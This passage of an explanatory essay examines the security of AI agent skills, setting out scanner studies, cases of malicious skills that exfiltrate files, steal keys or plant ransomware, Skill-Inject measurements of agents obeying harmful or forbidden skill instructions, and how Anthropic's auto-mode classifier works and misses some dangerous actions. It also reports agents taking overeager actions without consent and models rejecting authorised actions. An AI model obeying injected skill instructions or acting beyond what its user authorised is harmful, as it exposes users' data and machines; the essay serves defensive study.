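Yang and colleagues tested their six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, some from real marketplaces and some that researchers had constructed. They ran each scanner that uses a language model with three different models, which accounts for the ranges here:

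| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, without a model | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, with a model | 88.1–95.1% | 16.6–17.8% |
| SkillSpector, without a model | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector, with a model | 68.7–94.2% | 7.0–22.2% |
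| AI-Infra-Guard | 79.8–87.5% | 7.3–13.6% |
| skill-vetter | 92.4–94.6% | 6.3–30.8% |

Language models help detect malicious skills, especially when the attacks are written as ordinary sentences. But accuracy was generally lower on skills from real marketplaces than on constructed ones. Accuracy also depends on which harmless skills a test includes. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious skills but flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a small language model raised the number of false alarms to 40.

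The errors came mostly from misjudging purpose. The largest group of false alarms, 36% of those that Yang and colleagues analysed, involved access to passwords, keys or settings. One scanner blocked a phone-calling skill because it sent a key to the calling service, even though that service had issued the key. In many of the missed attacks, AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter detected the harmful behaviour but classified it as harmless or outside their task. Better instructions can reduce such mistakes. When the researchers rewrote skill-vetter's instructions, its average accuracy improved in eight of nine tests.

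Published tests have also found that scanners can be evaded, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Reading the instructions and the scripts together

A scanner can detect some attacks only by reading a skill's instructions together with its code. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations whose instructions end with a compulsory backup. The backup script sends the file to an outside server. A backup instruction and an upload script are each normal on their own, but here they combine to send the user's presentation to a stranger.

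Wang and colleagues designed MalSkills for such cases. It first lists the sensitive operations in a skill's instructions, scripts and settings, such as reading a file or contacting a server. It then builds a graph linking the operations that handle the same data. Finally, it uses fixed rules and a language model to search the graph for harmful chains of operations. On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged five of the harmless ones.

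Zhao, Wang and colleagues' Supply-Chain Scanner (SCS) translates the instructions into something close to a program. A language model turns each step into operations from a short fixed list. "Read the notes and upload them to this address" becomes two statements:

*v* = read_file(notes)

http_post(address, *v*)

The shared variable *v* records that the uploaded data came from the notes. SCS combines these statements with a similar analysis of the scripts. It labels each piece of data by how far its source can be trusted, how sensitive it is and what it can be used to do, then applies fixed rules to determine whether the flow of data is dangerous. In a check of 400 steps from real skills, the translation was fully correct for 92.5% to 94.5%, depending on the model.

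This gives prose a little of the structure that Java's verifier found in bytecode. But SCS records the actions specified in the instructions, which may differ from what an agent does after reading them.

In a test on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills, SCS caught an average of 95.2% of the malicious ones across five language models. Its precision, the share of its alarms that were real, averaged 80.2%, so it wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless skills. MalSkills did much worse on this test than on its own. It caught 93.7% of the malicious skills, but its precision fell to 61.8%, so it must have flagged well over half of the harmless ones. The two tests used different skills and models, and in each, the testers' own tool did best overall, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than either result.

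Both teams also searched real marketplaces and reviewed the alarms by hand. MalSkills flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and reviewers confirmed 400. SCS flagged 2,473 of 66,157, and reviewers, who also had evidence from trial runs, confirmed 627. As the base-rate arithmetic predicts, the share of alarms that were correct fell from 95% in the balanced tests to 65% for MalSkills, and from 80% to 25% for SCS.

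MalSkills raised 220 unconfirmed alarms in the marketplaces, only 0.15% of the skills it scanned. In its own test it flagged 5% of harmless skills, and at that rate it would have raised far more false alarms in the marketplaces. One likely reason for the difference is that the harmless skills in the test were popular ones, which may do more that looks risky than the average skill. Nobody knows how many malicious skills either tool missed in the marketplaces, because nobody reviewed all the skills they didn't flag.

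MalSkills found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three marketplaces that already ran their own security checks. Those checks had missed malicious skills, but a better scanner could still catch more of them.

### What app-store review had behind it

App review by Apple and Google can catch known malware and apps that crash, don't do what their listing promises, or request access they have no use for. A reviewer doesn't need to understand all of a torch app's code to question why it requests access to the user's contacts.

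Skill scanners rarely have a permission list to examine, because the skill format doesn't require one. SkillSpector's comparison of declared and actual behaviour was a major source of false alarms in Yang and colleagues' study. It raised some alarms only because a skill had no permission list. A required list that the harness enforced would make review easier and limit the damage when review failed.

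Review has failed on phones too. In 2015, some developers downloaded a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which added hidden code to their apps without their knowledge. Apple approved the apps. The hidden code could send out information about the phone, but the sandbox still confined each infected app. Apple removed the apps from its store after researchers discovered the tampering.

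Browser extensions also combine review with some confinement, but they have still had serious problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite research that found 4,410 Chrome extensions stealing people's search queries. They rate vetting as moderate for extensions and minimal for skills, and note that extensions run in a sandbox while skills can run code with full access.

Phone makers could therefore tolerate some mistakes in review, but a malicious skill that passes a scan can use whatever access the user's agent has.

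## Leaving the decision to the user or to the model

Neither a scanner nor a signature can settle whether the expense skill should email a user's report, because that depends on who the user's accountant is. The user knows this, so asking them just before the email is sent seems like the right remedy. Browsers, phones and agents have all tried some version of it. In 2026, some agents also began letting a model decide.

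### Consent dialogs in browsers and phones

Internet Explorer's dialog for an ActiveX control named the control and its signer, and the user clicked yes or no. The user could also tick a box to trust everything else from the same publisher. Sun's Java plug-in had a similar dialog for signed applets, with buttons to grant full permissions for one session, grant them permanently or refuse. According to O'Reilly, users could also set Internet Explorer to ignore unsigned controls, run only controls from particular publishers, or accept any registered publisher. None of these choices concerned what the program would do. Someone who wanted to use the page had a reason to click yes, and the dialog usually contained nothing that would justify refusing.

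Early Android phones gave users more information. Before installing an app, the phone listed the resources the app would have permission to use, such as the camera or text messages, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Android 2.2 had 134 such permissions.

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether users read the permission list. They surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through advertisements inside phone apps, and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. People tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers asked the laboratory participants to find and install an app on their own phones and watched them do it.

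In both the survey and the laboratory study, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions during an installation. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know that permissions existed. Each person in the survey answered questions about three permissions, and only 3% got all three right. The researchers themselves wrote one question assuming that apps needed a permission to access the photo library, and later discovered that every app could view and edit the library without one.

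Felt and colleagues nevertheless called the system "neither a total success nor a complete failure". A fifth of the laboratory participants noticed permissions and understood them reasonably well, and a fifth could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. The researchers suggested that this minority could protect other users by writing reviews. That could work for a torch app that requests access to contacts, because the request is equally odd for every user. It would work less well for the expense skill, which might collect positive reviews from employees of the firm that wrote it.

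### One approval for everything, or hundreds of approvals

Agents can ask for consent when a user installs a skill and again when the agent wants to act. Li and colleagues describe two problems with relying on consent at installation. The approval covers whatever the skill directs in every later session, and it survives changes to the skill's contents because the user approved a name, not a particular version. In December 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks showed how such approval can be abused, using a skill that was supposed to convert GIF images. A user who approves an image converter has no reason to expect that the approval also covers downloading and running a program, but this skill downloaded and ran ransomware, which locks the victim's files, and returned a harmless message to the agent.

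Asking before each action avoids this, but developers who use Claude Code may face dozens or hundreds of questions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of them. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what part of their behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

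Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over the session, because the stakes did not change.

People do object when they are asked to approve a plan rather than a shell command. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections must be about quality rather than safety, but a plan at least describes the job in terms of what the user wants, which a shell command rarely does.

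Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permissions, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. A sandbox can reduce prompts more safely, because a command that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need approval. But Anthropic describes its sandbox as high-maintenance, since users must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

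### A skill is outside text that the model should obey

If users won't read the prompts, the model could refuse harmful instructions itself. Developers already train models to resist prompt injection, mostly by teaching them to treat outside text as data. One method ranks sources of text, so that the model follows its developer and its user but ignores commands in a tool's output. Another puts special markers around outside text. Some developers also use detectors that look for commands where there shouldn't be any.

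These methods all assume that there is some text an agent should never take instructions from. An agent can distrust a command in a receipt without judging its merits, but it can't do that with a skill, because a skill is meant to be followed. In *Skill-Inject*, Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) conclude that the usual defences don't apply, because instead of separating instructions from data, an agent reading a skill has to separate bad instructions from good ones.

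Ranking the user above the skill would help only when their instructions conflict. A user who asks for the March expenses hasn't mentioned email, so the skill's instruction to email the report doesn't contradict anything they said. The model therefore has to judge the instruction on its content.

### How often models followed harmful skills

Schmotz and colleagues measured how well models do this. They added harmful or questionable instructions to 23 skills and gave the skills to Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI along with ordinary tasks, in 202 combinations. Thirty of the added instructions were so destructive that no agent should follow them. Another 41, like the instruction in the expense skill, could be legitimate or harmful depending on the user's circumstances.

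For these 41, the researchers gave the agent a policy that authorised the action in some runs, a policy that forbade it in others, and no guidance in the rest. The same sentence could therefore be right in one run and wrong in another, which the usual test sets of "malicious" and "harmless" skills don't allow.

The models dated from late 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. In single runs, they carried out the plainly destructive instructions between 8.5% of the time (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini). With no guidance, they carried out the ambiguous ones between 41% and 79% of the time. Those runs aren't clear failures, since the action might have been what the user wanted. The runs with a policy are more informative, and the researchers give averages for three of the models:

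| What the policy said about the action | How often the agents carried it out | What a perfect agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 26.1% | 0% |
| No policy | 46.8% | Unclear |
| Authorised | 43.1% | 100% |

A prohibition helped, but the agents still disobeyed it in about a quarter of runs. Authorising the instruction worked no better than saying nothing about it. The agents seem to have reacted partly to how suspicious the instruction looked, and too little to whether it was allowed.

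The researchers found a similar weakness when they had models screen skills before use. The models recommended 88% to 99% of the unaltered skills and caught most of the altered ones. But when a policy authorised the added action, most models still rejected the skill.

Putting the harmful action in a script instead of in SKILL.md raised its success rate from 53.7% to 62.8% for the destructive instructions and from 53.8% to 71.8% for the ambiguous ones. In many cases the model ran the script without reading it.

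Newer models resist ordinary prompt injection much better. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Digital Applied, 2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, which gives a success rate of 0.41% for attacks on coding tasks that adapted to the model's responses, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of those that arrived through outside content. These scores are already out of date, because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. They also don't measure how much better models have become at judging skills, since a model can score well by ignoring instructions in outside content, but it can't use a skill without following its instructions.

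### A separate model that approves actions

Anthropic has also given the user's job of approving actions to a separate model. Its "auto mode" became the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August 2026. Anthropic explains how it works:

1. A probe scans text from files, web pages and tools before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning.
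2. When the agent wants to act, the harness immediately allows tools that only read, and edits inside the project folder.
3. A classifier, which is a separate model, examines most other actions. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning through it step by step.
5. If it still objects, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness asks the user.

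The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of tools. An attacker therefore can't affect its decision with persuasive text on a web page, and the agent can't do so by arguing for approval.

This design avoids part of the difficulty with skills, because the classifier checks whether the user authorised an action rather than whether an instruction is malicious. In the expense example, the user asked for the month's expenses and the agent is trying to email them to an outside address. The default rules forbid sending data to a service the user never specified, so the classifier would probably block the email without assessing the skill's author.

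The classifier would probably also block it for the employees of the firm that wrote the skill, until someone added the accountant's address to the list of trusted destinations. People install skills to avoid spelling out every step, but the classifier treats steps that nobody spelled out as unauthorised. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But those actions came from Anthropic's own employees, and a skill that mainly sends things to other people could trigger the rules much more often.

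The classifier also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that overeager, but not hostile, agents had taken in real sessions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

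It still did far better than the testers. Anthropic gave it the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and the published totals imply the following breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the user and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. So a tired user adds very little protection, though a careful one might add much more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

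Attackers are a harder test than dangerous commands chosen in advance. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses, so 7% is not the miss rate in normal use.

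Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 5.83% with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% without. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so they were new to all the models tested, but a determined attacker would tailor the attack to the model in use.

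### How small failure rates add up

A model may be able to make this decision well because it can consider intent, which no bytecode verifier could do. For example, it can notice that a request to add up receipts is no reason to upload the user's passwords. *SkillSecurer* (2026), a paper on finding and repairing dangerous skills, describes a benchmark of 3,944 malicious skills. Scanners without a language model caught 21% to 35% of the attacks that tried to inject instructions or take control of the agent. Detectors that used a language model caught up to 98%.

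But software fault isolation kept every write inside the module's memory, however often a hostile module tried to escape. A model that resists 99% of attacks fails once in a hundred attempts on average, and the attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*:

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
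|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

GPT-6 Sol's score for outside content would put it near the bottom row, and the recent Claude models without auto mode would be near the top. Even the perfect result in auto mode doesn't rule out occasional failures. If an attacker's true success rate were 0.4% per attempt, all 720 attempts would still fail in about one of every 18 such tests, and the attacker would have a 98% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

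The evidence from skills is against the assumption that repeated attempts succeed independently. Schmotz and colleagues also counted how many of the destructive instructions worked at least once in five runs that varied the skill, the task and the instruction's position in the file. Claude Opus 4.5 followed such instructions in 15.9% of single runs. Five independent attempts would raise that to 58%, but the measured figure was 16.7%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the single-run rate of 42.7% should have risen to 94%, but it reached 72.2%. The comparison is rough because the single and repeated runs used somewhat different sets of instructions, but all eight models fell short of the prediction. This is probably because each model nearly always resists some instructions and nearly always follows others, so repeating a failed attack gains little.

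That helps a user whose agent faces the same attack repeatedly, but it is less reassuring for a marketplace, where one skill may reach thousands of agents. Suppose 10,000 agents load a malicious skill and the average success rate is 0.1%. The expected number of victims is ten, whether or not the attempts are independent. If they are independent, the actual number will nearly always be close to ten. If most of the agents run the same model and react alike, such a skill will usually fail everywhere but occasionally work on thousands of machines at once, as a flaw in Java's verifier worked on every computer with the same version.

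## Updates, recalls and the withdrawal of applets and ActiveX

The harm from a flaw that attackers can exploit on every machine depends largely on how quickly someone can fix it everywhere. For applets, several parties shared this power. Oracle fixed flaws in the Java runtime, but the fixes helped only users who installed them. A website's owner could replace an applet at any time with a safer or more harmful version, which visitors got the next time they loaded the page. Browser makers eventually stopped applets from running at all.

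### Old copies of Java

In February 2012, Oracle fixed a serious flaw in Java. Apple distributed its own version of Java for the Mac and didn't release the fix until April. By then the Flashback malware had infected about 600,000 Macs, many of them through that flaw.

Windows users got updates directly from Oracle, but installing one didn't always remove the danger. Oracle settled 2015 charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that its updater had deleted only the most recent earlier version of Java and left older ones on the computer, where attackers could still use them.

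Fraunhofer IEM (2016), one of the institutes behind Holzinger and colleagues' study of exploits, calls Java criminals' number one attack vector in 2013 and 2014. The Next Web's *Oracle is finally killing off the Java browser plugin* (2016) reports the antivirus company Kaspersky's claim that the plug-in was responsible for half of all cyberattacks in 2012. That is plausible only as a share of attacks that exploited a software flaw, since much malware works by tricking people. Neither claim separates attacks on old flaws from attacks on new ones, so we can't tell how many attacks faster patching would have prevented.

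### From click-to-play to removal

Browser makers first made plug-ins harder to run. With click-to-play, the browser showed an empty box in place of the applet and started the plug-in only if the user clicked. *Saying Goodbye to Our Old Friend NPAPI* (2013), a Chromium Blog post about the standard interface through which Chrome and Firefox ran plug-ins, mentions that Mozilla planned this for every plug-in except the current version of Flash. Chrome already blocked Java by default for security reasons, yet 8.9% of its users had run Java in the previous month, presumably because they or their employers had allowed it.

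The main steps after that were:

| Date | Who acted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Oracle | Java blocks unsigned applets by default |
| January 2014 | Google | Chrome blocks most other plug-ins by default |
| April 2015 | Google | Chrome 42 turns off NPAPI, with an override for those who need it |
| September 2015 | Google | Chrome removes the override |
| March 2017 | Mozilla | Firefox drops all plug-ins except Flash |
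| July 2022 | Microsoft | Office blocks macros in files from the internet by default |
| October 2024 to April 2025 | Microsoft | Office disables ActiveX controls by default |
| March 2026 | Oracle | JDK 26 ships without the Applet API |

The Register's *Chrome version 42 will pour your Java coffee down the drain* (2015) records the decisive step in ending applet support in Chrome. Oracle then took more than a decade to remove what remained of applet support in Java. According to OpenJDK's *JEP 504* (2024), the Applet API was deprecated in 2017, and the last tool in the Java Development Kit that could run an applet was removed in 2018. Inside Java's *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* notes that updates to Java 8 still support applets for a few old browser installations.

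Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, the main program that ran ActiveX controls, in June 2022, although the newer Edge browser keeps a compatibility mode for old company websites. Office documents could also contain ActiveX controls, so Office needed a separate change.

Microsoft left macros in Office but restricted them by origin. Windows marks files from the internet, and Office now blocks macros in marked files. Users could previously enable these macros with one click on a warning bar, but now they have to remove the mark first or store the file in a trusted location. Microsoft began the change in early 2022, reversed it in July after users complained, and resumed it later that month.

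### How much of this was due to security?

Google blocked Java for security reasons, and AppleInsider reports that Apple stopped including Java in OS X by default because of its history as a route for attacks. But when Google announced the end of NPAPI, it cited hangs, crashes and code complexity as well as security incidents, and noted that mobile devices didn't support the interface. Oracle attributed its own decision to browser makers' withdrawal of plug-in support. That explanation is true but incomplete, and Oracle had little reason to dwell on Java's flaws.

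Pages with applets were also slow to load because they had to start the Java runtime before they could show anything, and many users first had to install the plug-in. The iPhone never ran applets. Meanwhile, JavaScript became fast enough for most of what applets had done, and browsers began to play video without plug-ins.

Google's figures allow a rough test. Schuh (2014), in *The Final Countdown for NPAPI*, gave the percentage of Chrome users who launched each plug-in in a month. The last column is calculated from these figures:

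| Plug-in | September 2013 | May 2014 | October 2014 | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silverlight | 15% | 13.3% | 11% | −27% |
| Google Talk | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7% | −20% |
| Java | 8.9% | 7.2% | 3.7% | −58% |
| Facebook | 6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | −50% |
| Unity | 9.1% | 3.1% | 1.9% | −79% |
| Google Earth | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | −99% |

Java was the only one of the six plug-ins that Chrome already blocked for security reasons. If security had been the main cause, Java should have declined fastest, but Unity, a plug-in for games, lost a larger share of its users. This evidence is weak, because Google had announced the end of all six, which gave developers a reason to leave every one of them. Google Earth's use also fell so abruptly that the drop may reflect a change to that product alone. Still, the figures look more like a general move away from plug-ins than a move away from Java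 in particular.

Flash is a better comparison. It also had a long list of security flaws, but it stayed in Chrome until the end of 2020 because many websites still depended on it. Google shipped Flash inside Chrome and updated it along with the browser.

The macro case has fewer competing explanations. No new technology had made macros redundant, and Microsoft gave security as its reason for blocking them. But the company did so 23 years after the Melissa virus, and it still allows macros in files that users create themselves.

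The disappearance of applets is poor evidence that users or companies will abandon skills because they are unsafe. Applets had few users left by 2015, while skills have hundreds of millions of installations and no obvious replacement. Macros are a closer precedent, and they suggest that agent makers will tolerate years of abuse before restricting skills, and will then restrict those from strangers.

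An old copy of Java was dangerous for as long as it stayed on a machine, so the lesson about patching holds regardless of why people later stopped using applets.

### Who can change a skill after review

In one way, agents are easier to repair than Java was. Many agents use a model that runs on its maker's servers, so the maker can replace it for everyone at once. Harness makers can also send out updates, although users of local software still have to receive them.

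The skill itself is harder to keep track of. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) describes installing a skill as copying a folder to where the agent looks for it, with no further approval from the user. Authors then revise their skills in place. Users who have an old copy may never receive a correction, but those who update automatically will also receive any change a dishonest author makes.

A copy of a skill can start to behave differently even if nobody edits it, as AIR's test skill did in June 2026 when AIR changed the outside page it relied on. According to Hoppe, AIR's Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo described the experiment in *The Story of Skills*, published on 22 June, and said it took less than an hour to prepare. The skill offered to build a web page using a Google design tool. AIR got it into a public collection of 156 skills that had about 36,000 GitHub stars, which users give to show approval,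 and then advertised it on Instagram.

The documentation link in the skill at first led to Google's real pages, and scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, as well as those used by skills.sh, rated the skill safe. AIR later substituted a page with instructions for agents to run a script. The script sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else.

Hoppe points out that an honest author might have written every instruction the same way, and that only the address was wrong. A reviewer could have caught this by checking who owned the address, but not by looking for suspicious wording.

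AIR is the only source for the figure of 26,000 agents and for the claim that it could have taken full control of them. The Hacker News (2026) advises scepticism about both because AIR used the report to promote a marketplace it was launching. The underlying weakness exists whether or not either claim is true.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a skill on ClawHub that gave advice on banks and brokerages. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of products from the publisher's server and told the agent to recommend them through links that earned the publisher a commission. To a user, the recommendations would look like the agent's own advice. The publisher could change them at any time without updating the installed skill.

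### Clean copies that later turned malicious

*Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an August 2026 report from the security company Zenity, uses public records to reconstruct a real campaign in which the attacker changed the skills themselves. In early July, someone copied the repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar name. The copied skills appeared on the marketplace skills.sh on 5 July, still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker altered their installation guide so that agents would run a program that stole passwords and keys. The skills were eighth on the marketplace's trending list that day.

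Zenity noticed the altered skills late on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of its report, 22 days after the alteration. By then skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installations across the group. One user can install several of the skills, or the same skill more than once, so this figure is not the number of victims, and Zenity doesn't know how many people the attacker robbed. Like AIR, Zenity had a product to promote, and Zenity (2026) announced a free service for analysing skills along with the findings.

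The same attacker also published two packages that month on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Outside researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, while the skills went unnoticed for three weeks. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the first package contained the program that did the stealing, while the skills told the agent to fetch it. Despite the quick detection, both packages recorded downloads until 26 July.

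Some users rely on a waiting period, such as Workloft's 14 days. If Workloft had been using one of these skills when the attacker altered it, the wait would have ended on 25 July, eight days before the removal. Waiting helps only if someone else discovers the problem in the meantime, so it would have worked well for the PyPI packages.

An attacker can hijack an established repository instead of building a reputation. Li and colleagues point out that the payload then arrives as a routine update to people who already trust the repository. Some marketplaces make this easier by storing only a link to a GitHub repository. If the owner changes their account name, a stranger may be able to claim the old one. CraftedSignal (2026) summarises a study that found 121 skills pointing to seven repositories exposed in this way, the most popular with over 2,000 downloads. Older package libraries have had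 similar trouble with publishers' accounts tied to expired email domains. Risky Business reports that the Python security team removed more than 1,800 such addresses and made the account holders confirm a working one.

### Browser extensions that changed hands

In June 2020 the developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it to an unknown buyer. Chrome automatically installed the new owner's versions, one of which could run code from outside servers. Its good reviews dated from the previous owner. In February 2021 Google removed the extension from the store and disabled it in users' browsers.

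In December 2024 an attacker tricked an employee of the security company Cyberhaven into giving access to the company's Chrome store account, then published a malicious version of its extension. Cyberhaven, which had about 400,000 users, replaced the extension roughly a day later. Automatic updates delivered both the malicious version and its replacement.

Both cases predict what happened to the Paperclip copies, where an approved name kept its reputation after the contents changed. A permission system doesn't prevent this, but it can limit the damage. If an update to a Chrome extension needs significantly more access, Chrome disables the extension and asks the user to approve it again. Chrome doesn't ask again if a new owner changes the extension without needing more access. Most skills have no enforced list of permissions that an update could exceed, so a harness can't make even Chrome's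 limited check.

### Taking back an installed skill

Marketplaces can delete a listing, block downloads and ban a publisher. ClawHub's daily rescans can catch a change to a skill's folder. Anthropic began scanning add-ons for malicious code in August 2026, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). Smaller companies can use the same kinds of add-ons but have to inspect the code themselves.

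Nobody has published a general figure for how long malicious skills stay available. The individual cases vary widely, and they don't all start the clock at the same point:

| Skills | Starting point | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A fake ClawHub tool | Discovery on 2 February 2026 | ClawHub removed it the next day, but a variant stayed up |
| 157 skills from two marketplaces | Researchers' report, early 2026 | 147 removed within 30 days, and the rest later |
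| A skill that evaded ClawHub's scanners | Public disclosure in March | Still available in mid-May |
| AIR's test skill | AIR's report on 22 June | File still public on 23 September |
| Paperclip copies on skills.sh | Alteration on 11 July | Removed after 22 days, within 12 hours of a report |

The first row comes from Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign*, which found that nearly 100 people had installed the surviving variant. The second row draws on two accounts of one study. The first account gave the number removed within 30 days, and the second, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), reports that all 157 are now gone. Unit 42 followed the skill in the third row, which ClawHub deleted after Unit 42 reported it.

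Marketplaces can evidently act fast once someone gives them a specific name. Most of the delay comes before that, so measuring removal time from the report leaves it out. Removing the Paperclip copies took 12 hours measured from the report and 22 days with the earlier delay included, which is closer to what users experienced.

Removing a skill from the marketplace also leaves copies elsewhere. In November 2026 AIR described another campaign, in which fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills installed a Windows trojan. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the publisher's original account was gone, but AIR still counted 487 public repositories containing the files, of which 413 were forks (copies that GitHub users make of one another's projects).

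Deleting a listing doesn't remove the copies already on users' machines, which are the most dangerous ones. After the Paperclip removals, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* relayed Zenity's warning that people who had installed the skills had to delete them by hand. Users who missed the warning wouldn't know to do this. ClawHub and skills.sh are less able to deal with installed copies than Google was with The Great Suspender, because Google controlled both the store and the browser that ran the extension.

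Microsoft could similarly disable an ActiveX control by setting a "kill bit", a Windows registry entry that stopped Internet Explorer from loading the control even if it was already installed. Microsoft sent these entries out with its security updates, mostly to block legitimate controls with dangerous flaws. This protected only users who installed the updates, but they didn't have to find and delete the control themselves.

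Agent makers could build an equivalent by having the harness check each skill's hash against a list of the hashes of known malicious skills before loading it. This would disable exact copies wherever they came from, including forks. An attacker could avoid the list by changing a single word, so the list would work best against copies people already have. It would also need to include web addresses, because a skill's hash doesn't cover what the skill fetches. Blocking AIR's address would have stopped every version of its skill that relied on that page.

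## Isolation by process, container and virtual machine

Isolation restricts what a program can reach whether or not anyone suspects it, so it can limit the damage from a malicious skill that a list of known ones would miss. Browsers still use this defence, though they no longer run Java applets. They run JavaScript from every website a user visits inside processes that have almost no access to the user's files.

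### How Chrome confined a web page

JavaScript had no command for reading the user's disk, but this protected users only as long as the browser had no serious flaws. The part of a browser that reads pages, decodes images and runs scripts is large and complicated. An attacker who found an exploitable bug in it could run machine code with the browser's permissions. In Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1, the browser normally had all of the user's permissions.

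Google designed Chrome on the assumption that attackers would keep finding such bugs. Barth, Jackson and Reis (2008), in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, explain how Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, splits the work between two kinds of process. A rendering engine handles the page, and a trusted "browser kernel" handles everything that touches the user's computer. Each tab has roughly one rendering engine to itself. A page goes through these steps:

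1. The browser kernel fetches the page and hands its contents to the rendering engine.
2. The rendering engine reads the page, runs its scripts and draws the result in memory. It has a restricted Windows identity, so Windows refuses nearly every attempt it makes to open a file or other resource directly.
3. The browser kernel copies the finished picture to the screen. It passes on the user's typing only when the user is typing into the page.
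4. If the page needs anything else from outside, the rendering engine has to ask the browser kernel. The kernel will fetch web addresses but normally refuses addresses that point to files on the user's disk.
5. If the page wants to upload a file, the browser kernel opens the window in which the user picks one. The rendering engine may then upload that file.
6. If the page offers a download, the browser kernel saves it in a designated folder and rejects certain risky file names.

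Step 5 has no permission prompt because picking the file grants the permission. With ActiveX dialogs, users had to judge a publisher they often knew nothing about, whereas anyone attaching a photograph to an email knows which photograph they want to send.

To estimate how much this design would help, Barth and colleagues examined 129 flaws that the makers of Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched in the year to July 2008. Of these, 54 let an attacker run their own code. In Chromium's design, 38 of the 54 (70%) would have been in the rendering engine, where the sandbox would have confined the attacker. Another 11 would have been in the browser kernel, and the researchers couldn't classify the other five, four of which involved ActiveX. In eight of the 11, the browser passed badly checked input to the operating system. More sandboxing would not have helped with these, because some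 trusted part of the browser eventually has to make requests to the operating system.

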